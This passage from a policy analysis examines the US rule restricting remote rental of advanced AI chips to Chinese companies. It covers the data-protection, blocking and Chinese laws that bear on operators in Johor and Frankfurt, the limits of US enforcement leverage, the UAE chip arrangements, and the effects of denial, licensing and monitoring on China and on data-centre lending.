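An operator may also have its own reasons to plead confidentiality, because an honest answer about an old Chinese customer could become evidence against it under BIS's new reading of the 2023 control.

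### Data-protection law in Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act 2010 covers information about individuals in commercial transactions. It does not stop the operator from revealing the fund's stake, because a fund is not an individual.

Different rules apply to the founders' names. The operator may generally disclose them with the founders' consent or for the purpose it stated when it collected them. The Act also allows disclosures that the law requires, but it is doubtful that US law counts.

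Malaysian law sets further conditions on sending the names abroad. Since April 2025, it has allowed companies to transfer personal data to a country whose law is substantially similar or that protects the data equally well. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the operator would be safer relying on an exception, such as having consent or having taken all reasonable precautions to protect the data.

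Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act 2012 applies when Tembusu sends the founders' details to Johor. Tembusu must ensure that the recipient protects the data to a comparable standard, usually through a contract, which can also specify when the operator may pass the details on. The Act's main duties cover passport scans and home addresses, but not business contact information such as a director's name, title and work email address.

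Neither Act is likely to block the manufacturer's request if the operator prepares for it. When opening the account, the operator can tell the founders that it may share their details with chip suppliers and US authorities, and ask for their consent. This is harder if the operator collected the details in 2024 solely to run the account, because it would have to contact each person again.

### If the data centre were in Frankfurt

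The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would apply to an operator in Frankfurt even if the people in its files lived in Singapore. Under Article 48, a foreign court or authority's order to hand over personal data has legal force in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article still allows transfers on the GDPR's other grounds.

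The manufacturer's question is not an official order, so Article 48 does not apply to it. The operator would still need a lawful basis for disclosing the founders' names and another for sending the names to the United States. If BIS sent a subpoena directly to Frankfurt, Article 48 would apply, and the subpoena alone would not be sufficient reason to comply.

Since September 2025, Article 32 of the EU Data Act has required cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if this would conflict with EU or national law. If no international agreement covers a foreign order, the provider may comply only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific, proportionate and supported by reasons. A court there must also be able to review the provider's objections and take account of interests that EU law protects.

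A BIS order for one tenant's allocation records, in a case about a suspected violation, might meet these conditions. An order for every customer's file would be much harder to defend as specific. Even if an order were not specific enough, Article 32 would forbid the disclosure only if disclosing the records conflicted with another law, such as one protecting trade secrets. It is unclear how far the article covers an operator's own business records, since it is mainly meant to protect data that customers entrust to a provider.

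No court or regulator appears to have applied either article to a request under the remote-access rule.

### Laws against complying with foreign restrictions

Some laws go further and forbid companies to comply with another state's restrictions, for example by turning away a customer.

The EU blocking statute, a 1996 regulation, forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex and lets them recover damages caused by those laws. The annex lists US laws on Cuba and Iran but not the Export Administration Regulations. An operator in Frankfurt can therefore follow the remote-access rule and refuse access to a Shenzhen company without breaching the statute.

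Cutting off an Iranian customer would be more complicated. Telekom Deutschland ended its telephone and internet contracts with Bank Melli Iran's German branch in 2018, when the United States was restoring sanctions on the bank. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the bank could rely on the blocking statute in a German court. If the evidence suggested that Telekom was obeying one of the laws listed in the statute, Telekom would have to prove that it had another reason for ending the contracts. An operator that cut off an Iranian tenant might similarly have to show that it was following the chip rule, which the statute does not list, rather than the listed Iran sanctions.

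China's laws are much broader. Rules that its commerce ministry issued in January 2021 apply when foreign law keeps a Chinese company from doing normal business with a company in a third country. A Shenzhen company that loses access to machines it rents in Johor closely fits that description. The company has to report the restriction within 30 days. The ministry can then prohibit compliance with the foreign law, and the company can sue in China if someone's compliance harms it.

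The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 applies without such an order. Article 12 forbids anyone to carry out or help carry out a foreign state's discriminatory restrictions against Chinese citizens or organisations, and lets those harmed sue in China. Regulations from March 2025 allow Chinese ministries to summon offenders and order them to change their conduct. A revised Foreign Trade Law, in force since March 2026, strengthens the government's powers to restrict trade with foreign companies it considers harmful to China's interests.

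A fourth law, China's Data Security Law, could stop the operator from learning who owns Tembusu. Article 36 forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. The Shenzhen fund would be sending its list of investors to a company in Johor, not to a court or law-enforcement agency. But if the fund knew that the list would go on to BIS, the Chinese authorities could object that it was supplying BIS indirectly, so the fund might well decide not to reply.

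In October 2025 China used a related power against TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them. It put the company on its unreliable entity list and barred organisations in China from giving it data. But no published Chinese order or judgment appears to concern rented computing power, so these laws are only possible obstacles for now.

Chinese law matters most to companies with assets or customers in China. A Malaysian operator with neither can largely ignore a Chinese judgment, but Alibaba Cloud, which has six data centres in Malaysia according to UA.News, cannot. If Alibaba rented machines from the operator and resold access to them, the operator would have to ask Alibaba about its clients, and Alibaba would have to consider Chinese law before answering.

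### How US officials can obtain the evidence

The simplest solution for the manufacturer's request is consent by contract. Tembusu can agree to let the operator disclose who owns Tembusu, and can get its founders' consent too. The agreement does not bind Tembusu's clients or override Chinese law.

Once the manufacturer has the operator's answer, BIS can obtain it in the United States, because the EAR require companies to keep export records for five years and produce them when BIS asks. US officials can therefore get evidence from Johor without Malaysia's help, but only what the operator chose to write.

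BIS or the Justice Department might also want the underlying records. If Tembusu rented from an American cloud company in Johor, investigators could use the CLOUD Act. This 2018 law requires providers of communications and remote computing services to hand over records in their "possession, custody, or control", even if the records are abroad. Investigators can obtain a customer's name, payment details and session times with a subpoena, but generally need a warrant for the contents of its files.

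The Act does not create jurisdiction over a foreign company that US courts could not otherwise reach, so it is of little use against a Malaysian operator with no American presence. It also does not help with the server manufacturer, because the manufacturer provides no cloud service to Tembusu.

*Key players* (Rogers, 2025), an industry analysis for data-centre customers, identifies two more limits. Colocation landlords are typically outside the Act because they don't manage their customers' data. A customer can also keep its encryption keys on its own dedicated hardware, so the provider has no readable data to hand over. The second limit matters less for attribution, since the provider can still read its own invoices and allocation records.

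Under the Act, the United States can also sign agreements that let each country's authorities send orders directly to the other's providers. It has such agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia, but apparently not with Malaysia or Singapore.

US prosecutors who want a Malaysian operator's own records can ask the Malaysian government for mutual legal assistance, in which one state gathers evidence for another's criminal case. The two countries have had a treaty on this since 2009. Such requests often take months, and Malaysia can refuse if the conduct would not be a crime under its own law.

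This makes the treaty much more useful against smuggling than against renting. Falsifying papers for a shipment of servers would probably be a crime in both countries. But Malaysia has no law against renting chips to a Shenzhen company without a US licence, so it could refuse to help with a case that involved only such renting.

The United States has similar treaties with Thailand and Brazil. It has no general treaty with Singapore or Indonesia, though Singapore's law lets Singapore assist in individual cases.

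### What Malaysia and Singapore enforce themselves

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export AI chips of US origin or ship them through the country. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The requirement helps Malaysia learn of chips that leave, but a Chinese company that uses chips in Johor remotely needs no permit.

In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors used ordinary criminal law to charge three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about where servers would go. The servers, worth about $390 million, went from Singapore to Malaysia. The prosecutors do not have to prove a breach of US export law, because deceiving a supplier can itself be a crime in Singapore. If Tembusu lied about its owners to obtain the chips, the people responsible might face a similar charge. The possibility of a criminal charge gives a signed declaration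 more force than a contract would.

Singapore began its own investigation of Megaspeed in February 2025. Josephine Teo, its digital development minister, says in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* that it learned of BIS's interest only around June. Singapore wanted US help to check what Megaspeed had declared about the movement of its servers. It also sought information from Supermicro, an American server manufacturer, and says it received very little. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reports the home affairs ministry's complaint that the US Justice Department and the FBI gave little help despite repeated requests.

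This is Singapore's account, and Teo herself said that law-enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information. But in this case an Asian host state was asking for evidence, and the obstacles were in the United States.

### How governments responded to the rule

Malaysia quickly accepted the rule but had questions about what it meant. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 18 November that data centres should comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. According to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), he also wanted clarification on licences and on services to third parties, and would notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements.

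Johari was less accommodating about accusations that tenants had reexported chips. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, adding that Malaysia had received no evidence of reexports and wanted to see the shipping manifests.

A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, also promised compliance. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that Malaysia will tell data centres not to host, lease space to or otherwise serve companies the United States has blacklisted. That instruction goes beyond the Entity List's limits on supplies, but it does not cover Chinese tenants that are on no list.

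CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the restrictions could reduce Malaysia's economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027 in the worst case. That case assumes that data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of ongoing construction is postponed.

Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and talking to US officials about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. They also said they did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Singapore has a commercial reason to press for access, since its cloud companies now need licences for chips that American competitors can bring in without them.

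Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil do not appear to have published detailed responses by early December 2026.

China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The published statement did not name a particular measure or law. Global News reports that the foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

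### The argument about sovereignty

The case against the rule is the same whoever argues it. Suppose a Malaysian company rents machines in Malaysia to a Chinese company. No American takes part, and neither Malaysia nor China forbids the deal. On this view, the United States has no right to decide who may use the machines just because their chips contain American technology. If every country that contributed technology to a computer could choose its users, the host state would have little control over its own economy.

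In reply, the United States can point to the purpose of its chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that models trained on rented chips could support weapons development and cyber-espionage, and this danger is the same whether the chips are in Shenzhen or Johor. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* quotes John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcoming the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes". The United States can also argue that it is setting conditions on its own technology, and that an operator who dislikes them can buy other chips.

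China has claimed a similar power. In October 2025 it announced licence requirements for certain foreign-made products that contain even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and suspended them a month later. This makes its objection to long-arm jurisdiction hard to accept as a general principle, although China could still be right to object to this rule.

The US reply works best for chips that nobody has bought yet, because buyers can consider the conditions first. It is much weaker for an operator that bought its servers in 2024, when BIS's published advice was that renting out computing power was not an export. That operator can no longer choose different chips. Malaysia and Singapore could have made this objection but chose to cooperate. Their cooperation is only limited evidence that they think the rule is fair, because both need American chips and BIS has threatened consequences for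 countries that tolerate evasion.

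## How the design depends on who can be compelled

Malaysia and Singapore have chosen to cooperate with the remote-access rule. Whether an individual operator cooperates depends more on what the United States can demand or withhold from it.

Merbau Compute, the invented Singapore company, rents the five hundred machines in Johor for a training run. BIS suspects that the run is for a company in Shenzhen. It wants the operator to identify its customers, keep logs, admit an auditor and, if the suspicion is right, cut off the service.

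### The same rental in four settings

If the operator is a subsidiary of an American cloud company, BIS can subpoena the parent for the customer files, invoices and allocation records it controls, including those in Johor. If the parent refuses, a US court can order it to comply and punish it if it still refuses. The parent can also tell its subsidiary to admit an auditor or to close Merbau's account.

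But a subpoena can obtain only records that exist, and no final US rule specifies which usage logs cloud companies must keep. BIS could require logs and audits as conditions of a licence, but American companies can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence if the supplier files monthly reports. BIS can therefore set conditions only when one of these companies applies to serve restricted companies above the threshold. American operators' chips carry the fewest conditions, even though the United States has more power over these operators than over any others.

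A Malaysian operator with no American presence can ignore a US subpoena. But if it wants 4,000 more Nvidia chips next year, it needs a licence for them, and BIS can make all four demands conditions of that licence. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes how data centres get controlled chips in exchange for maintaining American security safeguards. An operator that refuses the conditions can keep running its old chips but does not get the new ones.

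The chip supplier can apply the same pressure, sometimes faster than the government. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Commerce Department added the company to the Entity List 17 months later. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts has said that the department still has to explain the delay to Congress (bdnews24's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)).

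If the Malaysian operator has filled its halls with Nvidia chips and doesn't plan to build more, BIS has no pending application to which it could attach conditions. BIS can insist that the rental needs a licence and threaten to block later purchases, but the operator can decline to name Merbau and continue the rental. Only Malaysia can then force the operator to cooperate, and the rental breaks no Malaysian law.

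American suppliers have even less to withhold from an operator that uses non-US chips, such as Huawei's Ascend. US law may still cover these chips. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could break its rules, because Huawei probably relied on American technology to make them. That warning matters little to an operator with no American suppliers, lenders or customers. A chip made entirely without US technology would be outside the EAR, so § 744.24 would not apply however many the operator rented out.

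How common this last setting becomes depends partly on how fast China's chip production grows. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that, under strictly enforced US controls, the computing power installed in the United States in 2030 will be 17 times what Chinese companies can use if China's production grows slowly, but only five times if it grows quickly. Fast growth might also leave Chinese manufacturers with more chips to spare for operators abroad.

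| Control point | Information it can obtain | Action it can take | When the United States can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sale | Number and type of chips, delivery address, the operator's customer checks | Refuse the next shipment | The operator wants more US chips |
| Support and spare parts | Serial numbers of broken chips, software versions, sometimes locations | Withhold repairs, replacements and updates | The operator has US chips and can't get help elsewhere |
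| Operator | Customer files, payments, the machines each tenant had | Limit or close an account | The operator is American or needs something from the United States |
| Reseller | Its own customers' names, contracts and payments | Suspend a customer | The reseller is American, or its contract with the operator requires it to cooperate |
| Host government | Company registers, import papers, power use, and operators' records where its law allows | Order an inspection or shutdown, prosecute false declarations | The host government agrees |

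The host government is the only one of the five with power over the data centre in all four settings.

### Conditions, fines and blacklists

Licence conditions are BIS's most precise tool because it can write them for a single data centre. It can cap the number of chips for restricted customers or require a monthly report. Breaking a condition is a violation, so BIS would have to prove only that a report was missing, not who benefited from a training run. Conditions need not concern security. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that, to qualify for case-by-case review of H200 exports to China, an applicant has to certify that the sale won't delay orders from US customers.

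According to the Compute Law Blog, fines can reach $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. For servers worth $100 million, the maximum would be $200 million. People who wilfully break the rules can also go to prison for up to 20 years. These penalties are a serious threat to a company with assets in the United States, but BIS would struggle to collect a fine from a company that has none there.

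For most foreign operators, the Entity List is probably the greater worry. BIS also needs less evidence to list a company than to fine it. Its rule on Megaspeed, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), refers to a "significant risk" of diversion without stating that any took place. Suppliers need a licence to send the seven listed companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume that applications should be refused.

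BIS can therefore act on suspicions it could not prove in court, which also makes it easier to punish the wrong company. One of the seven is Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary. bdnews24 reports that Apex lent Megaspeed money in 2024 through Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary that pledged its entire business as collateral. Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" and says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

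Chris McGuire, who used to work on export controls at the US National Security Council, thinks the listing will have little effect. According to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), he objects that BIS did not apply the foreign direct product rule to Megaspeed, so foreign-made chips could still reach the company unless US rules cover them for another reason. The worldwide version of that rule and the five-country licence requirement seem to cover advanced Nvidia chips, so McGuire's objection is stronger for less advanced foreign-made equipment, which a data centre also needs.

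The EAR's General Prohibition Ten applies to companies other than suppliers. It forbids anyone to finance, store, use or service an item subject to the EAR if they know that a violation involving the item has occurred or is about to occur. If the operator in Johor obtained its servers unlawfully, its bank, landlord and repair company could all be breaking US law once they knew. BIS can use this prohibition after the chips have arrived, but the prohibition is most effective against companies with assets or business to lose in the United States.

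The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also threatened host states. If a country tolerates evasion, BIS will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status for the country in the US export-control system. It may also put the companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Import restrictions would hurt Malaysian manufacturers that have nothing to do with data centres, which gives Malaysia a strong reason to act. They would also hurt the manufacturers' American customers, so the US government might hesitate to impose them. BIS would also have to distinguish a government that tolerates evasion from one that lacks the staff to find it.

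### Why leverage falls once the chips are installed

BIS can withhold the entire cluster before a sale, but afterwards only what the operator still needs, such as spare parts, software updates and newer chips.

Cutting off spare parts shrinks a data centre slowly rather than shutting it down. Meta reported in 2024 that faulty chips or chip memory interrupted its Llama 3 training run about 200 times in 54 days, on 16,384 H100s. That is roughly eight faults a year for every 100 chips, and technicians can fix some of them without a new chip. If an operator with 4,000 chips lost 5% of its remaining chips each year and could not replace any, it would still have about 3,430 after three years. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* expects the listing to make it harder for Megaspeed to maintain and expand its data centres.

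The threat to withhold newer chips is stronger. A B300 has about 3.4 times the TPP of an H100, so an operator that can't upgrade will gradually lose customers to its competitors. But the threat works only if the operator expects to earn enough from new chips. Leaving fines aside, an operator gains from serving a restricted company without a licence if

G > p × L

Here G is the extra profit from that customer, p is the chance that BIS finds out and blocks the operator's purchases, and L is the profit the operator would then lose.

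Suppose the company in Shenzhen rents 4,000 chips and pays 50 cents more per chip-hour than anyone else would. Over a year, G is 4,000 × 8,760 × $0.50, or about $17.5 million. An operator that would lose $100 million in expected profit from an expansion does better to refuse the customer if it puts p above 17.5%. If it would lose only $10 million, it does better to accept, even if BIS is certain to find out.

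BIS can keep L high by licensing chips in instalments, so that the operator always has another delivery to lose. If BIS licenses a single large delivery instead, it gives up most of that leverage at once.

### Why operators may separate customers or sites

Section 744.24 gives operators a reason to keep restricted customers apart from others, because the licence requirement depends on which data centre a chip goes to, regardless of who will use that chip. An operator in Frankfurt that rents 800 H100s to a Shenzhen company supplies 12.7 million TPP. A supplier that knows about this must get a licence for every further advanced chip it sends to that data centre, even one for a German hospital. If the operator served the Shenzhen company from a separate site, with no link to the first, the hospital's chips would not need a licence under this section.

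Separation also simplifies record-keeping. In a shared data centre, workloads may move between connected facilities, and the operator then has to work out how much capacity each customer could use (Legal 500, *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue*, 2026). With a separate group of machines, the operator can count the chips and give an auditor the logs for that group alone.

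But a separate site can fail BIS's 50% test under the older control, § 744.23. If the operator puts the Shenzhen company's 700 H100s in a separate building, the site stays below the new threshold, but the company uses all of the building's computing power. The operator would have been better off leaving the chips in a larger data centre, where they would make up a smaller share of the total.

An operator could also set up a separate company for its restricted customers, hoping that any blacklisting would apply only to that company. BIS's suspension of the Affiliates Rule makes this more attractive, since a listing currently covers only the companies BIS names. In Megaspeed's case, BIS individually named the parent, Swiftdata, and several affiliates. According to Bot Mutiny, BIS also listed Megaspeed's original name, "7Road International", as an alias.

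### Chips in exchange for assurances

An operator is most willing to make promises before it receives its chips. The Data Center Validated End-User programme, which BIS created in October 2024, relied on this. BIS would approve a foreign data centre in advance, and suppliers could then ship chips to it without a separate licence for each shipment. Applicants had to describe their physical and digital security and their current and prospective customers, accept on-site reviews by US officials, and report regularly to BIS.

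In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule divided the programme into universal authorisations, for companies that wanted to build in many countries, and national ones. Both came with quotas and security standards (King & Spalding). The security standards relied largely on FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for unclassified data in the cloud. A company with a national authorisation could receive chips only in the country it named, and had to certify that it met the programme's compliance obligations (*US Department of Commerce Expands Controls on Advanced Semiconductors*). The White House put the quota for such a company at about 320,000 advanced chips over two years.

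BIS appears never to have announced an approval for a data centre. The remote-access rule removed the data centre programme, though according to National Law Review, the general Validated End-User programme remains.

The United States has instead negotiated with individual Gulf states. In May 2025, it agreed with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) on a planned 5-gigawatt cluster of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi. The two governments said they would develop know-your-customer checks for access to the cluster and reserve its computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The UAE also promised to bring its national-security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of US technology.

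That November, the Commerce Department allowed G42, a UAE company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. It made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but does not appear to have published them in full. Outsiders therefore can't tell how closely either company must check its tenants, or which records it must send to the US government.

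Under a July 2026 rule that made the UAE arrangement more formal, suppliers can send advanced chips to the UAE without a licence only if the recipient and every end user are on a list of approved entities (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026). The list includes UAE government agencies, two UAE AI companies and subsidiaries of certain large American cloud companies. Others can apply, and the Commerce Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, is supposed to decide within 30 days (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility*, 2026).

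The July rule's requirement to approve every end user may not cover tenants, because a company that only rents the chips may not count as an end user under the EAR. The more reliable safeguard is that the rule keeps the end-use controls in part 744 of the EAR in force for approved entities. Since November those controls have included § 744.24. An approved company in Abu Dhabi can therefore receive chips without a licence, but needs one before it knowingly rents 758 H100s to a Shenzhen company.

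The approval of the two UAE AI companies lapses on 6 April 2027 unless they "become US companies" by then or BIS decides otherwise. The rule does not define the phrase. If it means moving their headquarters or ultimate parent to the United States, BIS would gain the same power over them as it has over an American cloud company, including the power to subpoena their records. If they don't move, they will have to apply again to stay on the list, but they will keep the chips they received before the deadline.

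## Whether to forbid, license or permit and monitor remote use

The UAE received its chips in exchange for promises about who would use them. BIS could make a similar deal for Chinese tenants in Johor, approving a rental if the operator accepts a cap, regular reports and audits. It could also refuse all such rentals, or let operators take Chinese tenants without a licence as long as they monitor those tenants.

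### Who backs each policy

Denial has its strongest support in Congress, where the pending AI Overwatch Act would ban Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips.

Licensing is the current policy, although the executive branch may not have been united behind it. WilmerHale infers from the leading role of the Treasury and the National Security Council that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule. In Congress, the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer power to license rentals. Its House sponsor, Mike Lawler, calls such rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls, Tan reports. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republican and two Democratic senators behind the Senate version. Their agreement that BIS should have this power does not settle how often it should refuse a license.

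Monitored access has fewer declared supporters. The closest published proposal is probably Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme for customer checks. Nvidia's commercial argument for broad access, that it keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology, would apply equally if nobody monitored them.

Tan takes a middle position. He expects the US government will eventually have to restrict cloud access, but suggests that BIS could review only clusters large enough to train leading models.

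### The case for denial

Supporters of forbidding remote access want to treat rented chips like owned ones, since both can train the same models. By that reasoning, rentals should not be treated more strictly than sales. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* notes that the policy of selling H200s to China gives it high-end chips it would not otherwise have. If BIS is willing to license some of those sales, the same reasoning supports banning rentals of Blackwell chips but not of H200s.

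There is good evidence that Chinese laboratories use chips they cannot legally buy. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories show signs of Blackwell chip use. The laboratories must have rented or smuggled the chips, but these signs cannot indicate which.

Tan mentions the objection that INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta were enough to adapt a leading model but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. This seems too strong. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 18 months. That is too slow for the largest models of 2026, but DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on only 2,048 weaker H800 chips.

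Rented chips provide a fifth of China's total computing power, but ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of what is usable for training the most advanced models, because they tend to be in larger clusters.

How much would denial slow China down? In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops delay China's frontier computing power by a bit more than a month by the end of 2028. The share stopped depends on how much the rule covers, how much BIS approves and how much leaks through intermediaries. Suppose that the rule covers 95% of these rentals and that a quarter of what BIS refuses reaches Chinese companies anyway:

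| Share of computing power that BIS approves | Share of rented computing power stopped | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 7–8 months |
| 20% | 57% | 6 months |
| 60% | 29% | 3 months |
| All | 0% | None |

Only the rate of delay comes from ChinaTalk, and the table assumes that it stays constant. Even so, the table shows that the choice between denial and licensing matters less than the number of licences BIS grants. The table measures delay in computing power, and China's models may fall behind by less because Chinese laboratories can still, for example, learn from American models by distillation or use stolen ones.

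The security argument is harder to test. Tan reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. But the largest known customers are commercial companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and it is not publicly known how much of their rented computing power has helped the Chinese military.

### Whether monitoring would produce useful information

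One argument for permitting rentals is that they let the United States see what Chinese laboratories are doing. Tan points out that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect intelligence about foreigners abroad from US cloud providers.

Monitoring works best if the customer chooses an American provider. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries because Washington can collect less information there. Monitoring might therefore reveal less about customers who have something to hide than about those who don't.

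Providers would also have to see more of their tenants' work than they usually do, especially on bare-metal servers. No provider appears to have shown publicly that it can tell what a large tenant's work is for without that tenant's cooperation.

A provider can report how many chips each Chinese company rents without seeing what the company runs on them. Nobody collects that number now, so the reports would be valuable. BIS could get the same number just as easily by making reporting a condition of a licence.

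### Whether anyone has cut off access in time

Monitored access depends on someone cutting off a dangerous customer in time. In the best-known recent cancellation, Oracle called off a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November 2026 after US officials expressed concerns, according to ChinaTalk.

Officials can evidently stop a very large rental before any rule forbids it, at least if the provider is American. But they already knew about the customer they objected to, Tencent. It is unclear how many of the chips Tencent had begun to use, and there is no sign that Oracle had detected a dangerous training run. No provider appears to have publicly described finding a restricted company's large run and stopping it before it finished.

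When an operator stops a training run matters because the customer can save copies of its model as it trains. A one-terabyte copy takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second. If an operator stops a 90-day run on day 60, the customer loses the remaining 30 days on those machines but can take the latest copy to another provider and continue.

The operator may also have little reason to look for problems. The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’* describes a proposed $300 million loan to GMI Cloud, an Nvidia partner, for chips that Tencent would use in Thailand. Under one proposed term, GMI would have to repay the whole loan early if Tencent were added to a US restriction list. An operator with such a loan could face a financial crisis if it reported its main customer.

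### What a licence adds

A licence can carry the same conditions as a monitoring scheme, but it also lets BIS refuse access when nobody can confirm what a customer is doing. Under monitored access, the rental continues until someone finds a reason to stop it. Licensing with monitoring conditions is therefore better for large clusters, provided that BIS actually decides the applications.

ChinaTalk reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects about a hundred more license applications a year, or two a week, and has a record of being slow. An application that BIS never decides has the same effect as a refusal. BIS has also not said what it would approve, so an operator cannot tell whether a capped and audited rental to Tencent would have a chance. It says only that the restrictions should undermine restricted companies' ability to train advanced models, which suggests that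 it will tend to refuse applications for such training.

Another argument for permitting rentals is that the United States could save the threat of denying access for a more dangerous moment. In Tan's words, the administration "can pull this lever only once". Legally, it could deny access many times, because BIS can grant licences and let them expire. But each refusal encourages Chinese companies to find other sources, so a later threat would have less effect. Tan also notes, however, that closing off rentals could make licences for chip sales more valuable to Beijing in the meantime. Both arguments depend on how quickly China could do without American chips, because Washington can use China's dependence on them in negotiations only while it lasts.

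### Revenue and the move to Chinese chips

Rentals earn money for American companies, though much of it goes to foreign companies first. In December 2025, for example, Tencent arranged to use 15,000 B200 chips through a cloud company in Japan, in a deal worth $1.2 billion. Nvidia earns its share when the provider buys the chips, so denying remote access costs Nvidia little if another customer would buy them anyway.

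The larger commercial worry is that denying access will drive Chinese companies to domestic chips. Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*, citing Reuters, reports that the three companies plan to move part of their 2027 Nvidia spending to Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips and is considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting them. Huawei would remain its largest domestic supplier. Alibaba would spend more on its own chip division, T-Head, and ByteDance on chips it designs itself.

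This is fairly direct evidence that restrictions redirect spending, but it comes from unnamed sources, and the companies are still waiting to see how strictly the US government enforces the rule.

It is weaker evidence that China will replace the lost computing power soon. Chinese chipmakers are already struggling to meet demand, and SMIC, the largest of them, has had trouble expanding. TSMC, its much larger Taiwanese rival, has suspended some orders for advanced chips from Chinese designers after another part of the same US rule closed a way to avoid licensing. If SMIC's factories are full, a new order from Tencent mostly displaces another Chinese buyer's order. The extra money could still pay for new factories, but those take years to build.

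Denial was also not the only cause of the shift. Tan notes that Beijing was already requiring technology companies to use more domestic chips months before the rule. The rule's effect should therefore be judged against a China that was moving away from Nvidia anyway, perhaps more slowly.

Data centres outside China might switch too. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule could encourage an alternative set of AI technologies led by China, partly by restricting countries such as Malaysia that had counted on more computing power. This argument applies less well to § 744.24 than to the new licence requirement for five countries, which affects Malaysian companies, even those with no Chinese customers. According to Tan, Chinese suppliers have too few chips for now to offer these countries much of an alternative.

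### The first three weeks

The rule's clearest early effect has been on lending. Operators in Southeast Asia often borrow against contracts with Chinese customers, so banks have to consider what happens if those customers leave. NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*, relying mostly on unnamed people involved, described four troubled deals in late November:

| Borrower | Loan | Chinese customer | What lenders did |
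|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Some delayed the loan to make further checks |
| Aolani | $480 million | ByteDance | Several banks were reassessing it |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank declined and others asked more questions |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Tencent | At least one fund declined |

Lenders have also begun to enforce the rule themselves. Citi and JPMorgan added terms on US chip exports to a loan for Bridge, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Dina's *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (2026). *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (The News International, 2026) reports that by early December, lenders were increasingly asking borrowers to prove they held US export licences before drawing money to buy chips. A bank in Singapore can therefore block a purchase before BIS has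 considered it.

Some of this caution predates the rule. The Business Times reports that falling AI share prices had already made some lenders nervous, and they had been asking for termination fees and higher upfront payments for a couple of months. Analysts at S&P Global Ratings quoted by NDTV expect lenders to remain more careful even if Washington reverses the rule immediately.

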